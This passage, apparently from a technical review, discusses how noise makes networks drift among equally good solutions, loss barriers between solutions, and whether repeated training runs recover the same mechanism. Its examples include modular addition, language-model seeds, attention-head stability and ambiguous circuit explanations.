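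Drift can also erase the influence of the starting weights. Li and colleagues consider a linear model with d coefficients, only κ of them nonzero, and write each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights. If training starts from large weights in the lazy regime, gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to d to find the true coefficients. With label noise and small enough steps, gradient descent can find them from almost any starting weights using a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d.

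Damian and colleagues tried something similar with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but scored only 76 and 48 percent on test images. The worse one had first memorised random labels. They then continued training both networks with each label flipped at random with probability 0.2. Both moved to flatter regions of the loss. The better one reached the test accuracy of ordinary minibatch training from random weights, and the other came within one percentage point of it. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, so the starting points can't be strictly exact solutions. The results therefore support the theory but don't test its precise claim.

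### Other kinds of noise

The kind of noise determines how fast the network drifts and sometimes where it ends up. Shalova and colleagues show that dropout, which switches off random neurons or weights during training, can produce drift after about 1/(ησ²) steps, where σ² is now the variance of the dropout noise. Label noise takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. The faster drift follows the gradient of a function that, when dropout acts on single weights, mainly measures how much the loss rises when each weight is removed.

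This function is constant on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, so it gives no reason to move from one solution to another. Removing either weight makes the output 0 and the loss 1, whether the network is at (2, 0.5) or (1, 1). Any rebalancing therefore has to happen on the slower time scale.

Noise added directly to the weights also pushes them along the family at random. In a simulation by Ziyin and colleagues, gradient descent with such noise spread out along the hyperbola without limit, whereas minibatch noise brought the runs to the balanced solutions. So, depending on the noise, a run may keep moving among solutions indefinitely or settle in one place regardless of where it started.

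### Drift in the two-neuron recurrent network

Nothing in the theory depends on the layers having separate weights, so it also applies to the two-step recurrent task. There the trace τ and determinant δ of the recurrent matrix identify each exact solution. Differentiating the loss twice at a solution gives the trace of the Hessian,

2τ² + 2(3 + 4δ² + δ⁴)/τ².

In each of the two pieces this has a single lowest point and no other stationary point, at δ = 0 and τ = ±3^(1/4), or about ±1.32. If both targets receive label noise of equal strength, every solution in the piece with positive trace therefore drifts towards the same matrix,

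[0, 0; 0.76, 1.32].

The drift changes what the network does after the trained steps. The 45° rotation, with τ = √2 and δ = 1, is an exact solution whose state keeps circling. Its Hessian has trace 12, compared with about 6.9 at the flattest solution. As the network drifts, its two complex eigenvalues meet on the real axis and separate, ending at 0 and 1.32. The state then grows by 32 percent at every step after the second instead of circling. Apart from the jitter, the network solves the task throughout the drift. The solution that training reaches from tiny starting weights would also drift, since its Hessian has a trace of about 9, which is also above 6.9.

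### Crossing between pieces

Drift of this kind cannot move a network from one solution of w² = 1 to the other. The loss is (w² − 1)², and any continuous path from −1 to +1 passes through w = 0, where the loss is 1. The loss never exceeds 1 on the straight path, so the barrier between the solutions, defined as the smallest maximum loss over all paths, is exactly 1. The barrier between the two pieces of the solution set in the two-step recurrent task is also 1.

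Label noise doesn't move the weight across this barrier if the steps are small. With the noisy error e = 1 + ε − w², a step multiplies w by 1 + 4ηe, so w changes sign only if e is below −1/(4η). For η = 0.01, that means an error below −25, which can't occur when ε is ±0.5 and w starts near 1. The noise term in each step is proportional to w, so it vanishes at the top of the barrier, where w = 0. With two separate weights, a step multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 + 2ηe, so small steps preserve the sign of the sum and keep the network on the same arm of the hyperbola.

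Noise added directly to the weights can carry a network across the barrier, but rarely does. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a jump between basins should take at least on the order of e^(1/η) steps, where η is the step size. Halving the step size makes the drift along a family of solutions four times slower, but squares the estimated number of steps for a jump.

A loss barrier rules out continuous paths, but gradient descent can still jump across it with a large step, because it doesn't visit the points between one step and the next. For example, with η = 0.2 and a noisy target of −0.5, a single step takes the weight from 1 to −0.2 without passing through zero.

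### Drift after learning

Individual neurons can change what they respond to even when an animal's surroundings and behaviour stay the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Ratzon and colleagues ask whether slow movement among solutions could produce it.

In one experiment, a feedforward ReLU network learned to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next, with noise added to every weight update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed about constant. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden neurons became silent, meaning that they output zero for every input, and the remaining ones responded more selectively to the agent's position. A silent neuron adds no curvature to the loss, and small changes to its weights leave it silent, so noise in the weights favours solutions with many silent neurons.

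Ratzon and colleagues then ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, activations, learning rules and noise. In all but a few, fast learning was followed by slow, directed change at low loss. With label noise, fewer neurons fell completely silent, but their activity still became sparser. Without added noise, networks stopped changing after convergence under plain gradient descent but kept changing under Adam. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that Adam's adaptive step sizes act like noise near zero loss. Ordinary training may therefore keep changing a network even where theory for plain gradient descent predicts that it will stop.

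Once sparsity stops increasing, the network keeps moving at random among equally flat solutions. The neurons' responses still change, but statistics such as the fraction of active neurons stay constant. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses undirected drift in a linear network that learns continually from new samples. The weights fluctuate within limits around the set of minimum loss and diffuse along it. The response to a frequently presented stimulus drifts more slowly.

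Ratzon and colleagues compared the simulations with four sets of recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus where many neurons fire at particular locations. Each set covered 8 to 12 mice or rats, over periods from 200 minutes to 11 days. The number of active or location-specific neurons fell, and the average neuron carried more information about location. In a fifth set, recorded after the mice had known the track for six to nine days, neither measure changed. This fits the idea that directed drift comes first and random drift follows, but the recordings don't measure a loss or its curvature.

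Other explanations remain open. *Stability through plasticity* (2025) treats drift as diffusion in weight directions that don't affect the required output, without assuming a cause. It shows that such diffusion can make old memories less similar to one another, an effect researchers often attribute to learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes other proposed causes, including new memories overwriting old connections and random synaptic changes that further learning compensates for.

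Single neurons can drift without the network changing its mechanism. Two neurons could gradually exchange roles, as in the steps with a spare neuron, and a recording would show large changes even though the network computed the same thing in the same way.

### A change of mechanism within one run

Kurtkaya and colleagues observed a more fundamental change in a recurrent network of 100 neurons. They restricted its recurrent matrix to rank two so they could plot its dynamics in a plane. The network had to output 0 for 150 milliseconds and then 1 for 50 milliseconds.

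After the first sharp fall in the loss, the network had a line of slow points. The state moved slowly along this line during the delay and settled at a fixed point after the trial. With more training, the line bent into a curve. The loss oscillated for a while, after which the network had a limit cycle and repeated its response indefinitely.

The network's output passed through a sigmoid, which never reaches 0 or 1, so the loss was always positive and its gradient could still change the weights. The network was therefore not drifting along a family of exact solutions. The equations also contained no noise. The oscillations probably came from the finite step size, since the loss can't rise under gradient flow. The slow-point mechanism is very sensitive to large steps at long delays, which may be why the network left it.

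The run still connects the two mechanisms through a chain of small weight changes. The loss never has to return to its starting value, so the barrier between the two networks is at most about as high as the largest oscillation. A slow-point network and a limit-cycle network can thus be much closer in weight space than one would expect from their dynamics.

It also means that a network's type can depend on when training stops. A survey would have counted this run as a slow-point solution if training had stopped early, and as a limit cycle if it had stopped later. In another run, with a delay of 30 milliseconds, the fully trained network still had the intermediate form after 499,000 epochs.

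### Paths between networks that use different features

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers that relied on different features and looked for low-loss paths between them. They added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images and used its position to indicate the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on the original images did not use it.

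They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. To test this, they removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it and replaced the rest of the image. The definition concerns which features a network uses, so two recurrent networks could count as similar even if one stored its memory in fixed points and the other in a cycle.

Lubana and colleagues found a simple curved path between a ResNet-18 that used the box and one that didn't. They did so by optimising a single intermediate weight setting, which determines how the path bends. Networks along this path still classified images with boxes well, but networks along the straight line between the two did not, even after the researchers renumbered the neurons to match. Performance on the altered images changed along the curved path, as it must if the network switches from one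 feature to another.

They also state that a low-loss path always exists between sufficiently wide networks, which follows from the connectedness theorems of Nguyen and of Şimşek and colleagues. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path exists between two networks, even after allowing for weight symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms.

The result matters for fine-tuning, the continued training of a network on new data. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data in which 60 percent of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. They compared ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate with their own method. Their method deliberately creates a loss barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and it also penalises differences between the network's internal responses to images with and without the box. The table lists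 the accuracy in percent. For a replaced image, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the informative position | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box kept, image replaced | 83.4 | 8.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the network dependent on the box, although no fine-tuning image contained one. The other method almost removed this dependence, but it worked less well on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset. When 90 percent of the original training images had contained the cue, the network still followed it on 46 percent of the replaced images.

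Juneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2022. Models without a straight low-loss path between them generalised differently. Zhao and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that straight paths are not universal. They also give examples of rescaled networks with arbitrarily high barriers between them, which show why the conjecture has to allow for symmetries. Lubana and colleagues corrected only for renumbering and argue that other symmetries are unlikely to matter for networks found by stochastic gradient descent.

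Small examples show that a loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions does not reliably show whether they lie in the same connected piece of the solution set. The last column lists the highest loss on the best possible path between them.

| Two exact solutions | Peak on the straight line | Peak on the best path |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), for w₁w₂ = 1 | about 600 | 0 |
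| 1 and −1, for w² = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), for w₁w₂ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| the 45° rotation and the flattest matrix of its piece, in the two-step task | about 0.02 | 0 |

In the last row, the loss stays close to zero even along the straight line between the two networks, although one network's activity circles forever and the other's grows without limit.

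## Will the same mechanism appear when training is repeated?

The answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Two networks trained on one task can agree in at least four ways:

- Their weights are equal up to a weight symmetry, such as renumbering neurons or flipping signs.
- Their neurons have the same activity on the training inputs, once we match the neurons of one network to those of the other.
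- Their dynamics are of the same kind. For example, both settle at a fixed point, or both follow a limit cycle.
- They give the same outputs on new inputs, or when they run for longer than in training.

Networks whose weights are equal up to symmetry also agree in the other three ways, but networks can agree in one of those three ways and differ in another. A ReLU neuron can keep the same activity on every training pattern while its weights move along a half-line of solutions. Flip-flop networks with the same arrangement of fixed points had differently shaped activity. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, stronger feature learning made dynamics more similar across seeds but made behaviour on longer trials less similar.

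None of the four kinds of agreement is equivalent to being in the same piece of the solution set, as the recurrent network that returns −x shows. Its exact solutions satisfy p² + q·r = −1, where p is the weight of neuron 1 onto itself, and q and r connect the two neurons. Flipping the sign of neuron 2 flips the signs of q and r, which moves any solution to the other piece. The output comes from neuron 1 and stays the same for every input and at every later step. The two pieces therefore contain the same mechanisms, differing only in the sign of neuron 2.

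Solutions within one piece can differ in all four ways. With p = 0, q = 1, r = −1 and s = 0, the weight matrix is a quarter turn and the state circles forever. Raising s gradually to 3 keeps the loss at zero, because the output at step 2 doesn't depend on s, but the activity of the final network grows without limit. For the input 1, the quarter turn outputs 0 after a third step, and the final network outputs −3.

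### Ranges and categories

In this network, the slope of the loss with respect to s is always zero, so s keeps its starting value. If each seed draws s uniformly between −3 and 3, the trained values spread evenly over that range. The sign of q − r at the start determines which piece a run ends in, because gradient flow never changes that sign. If the starting distribution is symmetric, half of the runs end in each piece.

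A good report on these runs would give a range for s and a frequency for each sign of q. In general, measurements should vary by degree across runs when the solutions form a continuous family, while runs should fall into categories, each with its own frequency, when the solutions form separate pieces.

Inferring the geometry from the measurements is less safe. When p = 0, the state circles if s is strictly between −2 and 2 and grows otherwise, so sorting the runs by their dynamics would produce two types even though a path of exact solutions connects them. A smooth spread in one measurement also doesn't show that there is only one piece, because the values of s have the same spread in both pieces.

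### How many seeds does it take to see a rare type?

If a type of solution occurs in a fraction f of runs, the chance that it occurs in none of n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Seeing it at least once with 95 percent probability requires at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) runs, or roughly 3/f.

| Frequency of the type | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same formula, a few matching runs prove little. A type that occurs in 63 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of not appearing in any of three runs. The chance is the same for a type that occurs in 26 percent of runs if there are ten runs, and for one that occurs in about 6 percent if there are 50.

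Estimating how often training produces a mechanism takes more runs than finding the mechanism once. Yamaguti and Nakamura found one of two ways of removing the alpha rhythm in 7 of 20 networks. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true frequency is about 15 to 59 percent, so 20 networks are too few to tell which way is more common.

The calculation assumes that all runs share one configuration and that the researchers would recognise the type if they saw it.

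### Modular addition

Modular addition is the best-studied test of whether feedforward networks and transformers learn the same mechanism when training is repeated. A transformer is the architecture behind current language models, and its attention heads combine information from different positions in the input. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by n, which is like adding hours on a clock.

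*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early history. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer and found that it placed each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, for a few frequencies f. They reported that the network then added the angles. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and reported another, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. Doubling the angle of the average gives the sum of the two angles. But the length of the average is |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|, which is close to zero when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, so the network then has to rely on another frequency. Zhong and colleagues found that training settings affected which algorithm appeared, and that one network could contain both.

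Also in 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* used other groups to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A group is a collection of operations, such as the ways of shuffling a hand of cards, in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The evidence was mixed, because one family of circuits covered all the networks, but which members of the family a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

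Stander and colleagues disputed the algorithm itself in 2024. They found circuits based on cosets in networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions. For addition modulo 6, the cosets that group numbers by their remainder modulo 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

McCracken and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings by describing the algorithm less specifically. In their networks, nearly every first-layer neuron follows a wave of a single frequency in a and in b. The neuron is active when the answer lies in an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that are neighbours if one goes around the circle in steps of a suitable size. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together the frequencies leave only one. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder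 of 10 when divided by 13.

They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n. For n = 59, their bound implies that six random frequencies have at least a 95 percent chance of separating the correct answer from all others by a margin of 0.6, where the highest possible score is 6. There are 475,020 ways to choose six different frequencies from the 29 available. If each training run ended with a random set of six, two runs would almost never use the same set.

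Some of these differences are only in labelling. Multiplying every number by the same constant modulo 59 keeps all the sums correct, and a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. McCracken and colleagues use this symmetry to show that neurons of different frequencies have the same kind of response. But relabelling can't turn every set of frequencies into every other, and 16,380 different sets of six remain even after counting sets that match under relabelling as the same.

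Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the split between Clock and Pizza. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures with n = 59 and analysed neurons of the same frequency together. The summed inputs of these neurons form a flat disc, as in the Pizza, if each neuron shifts its waves for a and b by the same amount, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the two shifts are independent.

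Both kinds of transformer formed discs, including a trained Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in that model. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured how much the shifts differed between networks. The difference was 0.024 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.097 and 0.124 between each of them and a simpler network that adds the two embedded numbers directly. Only the architecture that keeps the two numbers separate at its input formed a torus.

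This is good evidence that the Clock and the Pizza, as they arise in training, are not two separate mechanisms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the disc and the torus as one mechanism, because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. That conclusion depends more on the level of description, because the disc and torus networks may use the same general algorithm but differ in their internal activity. In the disc networks, activity falls as a and b move apart, while in the torus networks it stays about even.

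The circle recurs more reliably than any other part of the mechanism. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition, from 2022 to 2025, that found it.

### The same algorithm in circuits of different size

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) shows that varying only the seed can hide an important difference. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, each combining an optimiser with a way of computing each neuron's learning signal. Every network that grokked, meaning that it learned to generalise some time after fitting its training data, used the same circle-based algorithm.

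To measure the size of a circuit, Sager and colleagues took the length aⱼ of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights and computed (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ². This effective number of neurons equals the width of the layer if all the vectors are equally long, and 1 if only one is nonzero. With Adam and ordinary gradients, the effective number was about 154 out of 256. It rose to 254 when they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a signal of equal size. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

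Training with Adam alone produced circuits of about 154 effective neurons, with little variation between seeds. When Sager and colleagues switched the learning rule after training, the circuit spread out or contracted while accuracy on new pairs stayed above 95 percent. The task therefore doesn't need a circuit of that one size, which repeating the training with Adam alone would not have shown. The result suggests a continuous range of networks, although with cross-entropy loss these networks are not exact solutions.

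Spread-out circuits keep working better when neurons are missing, but concentrated ones later learn subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using neurons they had hardly used before.

### Language models trained from several seeds

Nobody can describe the solution set of a language model, but researchers can train the model several times and compare the results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed determined the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

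Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less consistent. On two of the tests, van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of one reference seed using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 percent.

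Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy after their training loss suddenly spiked. Ten seeds per size are too few to tell how often such runs occur.

Training may give more repeatable results in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next word or part of a word. Early in training, the probabilities became more alike across seeds, then diverged sharply. Later, they slowly became more alike again in the larger models but never did in the smaller ones. They were more similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" than for rare words.

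These comparisons concern behaviour. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared internal activity in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 configurations of small transformers, using 50 seeds per configuration for models of two, four or eight layers and five for models of 12 layers. For each attention head, they recorded which earlier words it drew on and looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs.

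In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least repeatable, especially in deeper models. The residual stream, the running total that all heads add their results to, was more similar across seeds than the heads were. So different heads can add up to similar totals, much as different neurons can produce the same average rhythm.

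Bali and colleagues conclude that universality is a matter of degree. Their similarity scores fit a continuous range better than a set of separate types, but averaging them can obscure two distinct groups. The scores also depend on the test, since similarity fell sharply for longer prompts.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. This is reasonable for a claim about the architecture or the training data, but not for a claim about how one particular model works, because those details may determine the model's behaviour in an unusual case.

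### Several explanations of one network

Even if we fix all the weights, there may be more than one explanation of how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a lack of identifiability, after the term in statistics for parameters that data cannot determine. This is a separate problem from several networks solving the same task.

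An exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR, found 85 circuits that compute XOR correctly when the rest of the network is removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "one input is on and the other is off", and these use different gates. For two candidate algorithms, they tested whether changing an intermediate value in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their intermediate values to neurons.

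As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, probably because the network then has less unused capacity.

Language models cannot be searched exhaustively, but they show signs of the same difficulty. One common tool for studying them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features people can interpret. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that two autoencoders trained on the same activity can learn substantially different features if their seeds differ. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the features that fail to recur tend to lie in subspaces that do recur, so the autoencoders differ partly in how they divide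 up the same activity. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can also change when researchers use different but equivalent examples to find them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises the possibility that one network has a space of equally faithful decompositions. If so, even a network with fixed weights would have continuous families of explanations.

Comparisons between seeds therefore need a baseline. If a method finds different circuits in two networks, researchers should rerun it several times on one of them, with new seeds for the method and new examples, before concluding that the mechanisms differ. If the circuits from these runs differ just as much, the comparison is not evidence of two mechanisms. Researchers can also check the comparison on networks whose mechanism is known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026)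 does this by training transformers of different sizes to implement a given program.

### Does almost every exact solution violate an extra condition?

A July 2026 preprint, *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, draws a strong conclusion from the shape of the solution set. Suppose a network's outputs should always sum to 1, and that they do so in every training example. The preprint argues that almost no exact solution satisfies such a condition at every input, so gradient descent will almost surely find one that violates it. The argument is for feedforward networks and makes these assumptions:

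- The activation is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but ReLU does not.
- With one output, the number of weights exceeds the number of training examples by at least two.
- The solution set is a smooth surface that consists of a single piece.
- The architecture doesn't enforce the condition by itself, as a final step that rescales the outputs to sum to 1 would.

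The proof uses the identity theorem. A real-analytic function on a connected surface is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve within a two-dimensional surface. The amount by which each exact solution on the surface violates the condition at a new input is such a function, so if one solution violates the condition there, almost all of them do.

If the exact solutions don't all give the same output at a new input, almost none of them exactly match the output of the first training run there. Exact agreement is therefore too strict a test of whether two runs behave alike, so researchers have to choose a tolerance.

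For a network with a single output, the theorem's condition can allow only isolated values. A continuous output can't jump between them, so it has to be constant. The theorem is therefore interesting only for networks with several outputs.

The proof also needs an exact solution that violates the condition, and having enough weights doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, a network with one input, two linear hidden neurons and two outputs can be trained to return (1, −1) for the input 1. It has six weights and two equations, its activation is real-analytic, and its solution set is connected. But every exact solution returns (x, −x) for the input x, so the outputs always sum to zero, which isn't true for all weight settings of the same architecture. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that the network can fit the training data together with an arbitrary output at one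 more input.

If the solution set has several separate pieces, the identity theorem applies to each one separately, so one piece may satisfy the condition everywhere while another violates it. For example, suppose a linear neuron that uses the same weight w at every step is trained to return its input after two steps, and the condition is that its outputs after two and three steps are equal. The solution w = 1 satisfies the condition for every input, while w = −1 violates it for every input except zero. Half of the runs from a symmetric starting distribution satisfy the condition. This network has too few weights for the theorem to apply, but larger pieces could differ in the same way. The conclusion still holds if all the pieces are copies of one another under weight symmetries, because a violating solution in one piece then has a copy in each of the others.

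The preprint's inference from the solution set to the behavior of gradient descent has a gap. The preprint cites a result that gradient descent has zero probability of being exactly in a given set of measure zero after any finite number of steps, and extends this to the limit of training. The result need not hold in the limit, because the whole solution set has measure zero in weight space and gradient descent converges to it.

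For gradient flow, one can often work out how likely training is to reach particular solutions by tracing them back to their starting points. In the network with w₁w₂ = 1, for example, training ends exactly at (1, 1) only if the two weights start equal, which has probability zero. In the two-step recurrent task, neuron 1 stays at zero after every step only if the determinant of W is zero. These solutions form a curve within a two-dimensional set, so gradient flow almost never ends on the curve, but label noise moves every solution towards a point on it.

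The theorem also doesn't cover small violations of its condition. Outputs that always sum to between 0.999999 and 1.000001 violate it, but they are good enough for most purposes.

### Narrowing the solution set and telling types apart

Adding targets for intermediate steps removes solutions directly, as in the two-neuron task, but it requires knowing what the intermediate states should be.

Testing beyond the training range does not change the solutions, but it can show which type a run has found. For example, a fifth step distinguishes the four rotations that solve the four-step task.

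Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after its partner. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

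All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On strings where the rules disagree, many followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A small third group accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. These models can't have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal any of these differences.

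Internal activity on familiar strings also helped to predict which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting violations usually followed the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues disabled heads, they found that some of the heads that tracked violations worked against the nesting rule. A head's activity can therefore help predict which rule a model follows even when the head does not help the model follow it.

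Regularisation, such as weight decay, can make runs more alike. It sharply reduced the dimension of the solution set in the one-input networks of Eshima and Yamada. Bali and colleagues found that replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, made attention heads in their deeper models clearly more repeatable, with almost no change in performance. In the parentheses experiment, weight decay made models follow a rule more consistently, but the favoured rule depended on depth. Models with one or three layers moved towards counting and models with two layers moved towards nesting, so runs can agree more without agreeing on the intended rule.

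Reporting all seeds matters because discarded runs are not a random sample. If a mechanism occurs only in runs that researchers exclude as failures or outliers, running more seeds will not reveal it. A useful report gives how many runs were started, how many reached the required loss, how many found each type of solution, and the range of measurements within each type.

Varying the sources of randomness separately can also show whether a type depends on the starting weights or the data order. For each of 18 configurations, Li and colleagues combined five sets of starting weights with three orders of the training data. But with only 15 runs per configuration, a type that occurs in 18 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of never appearing.
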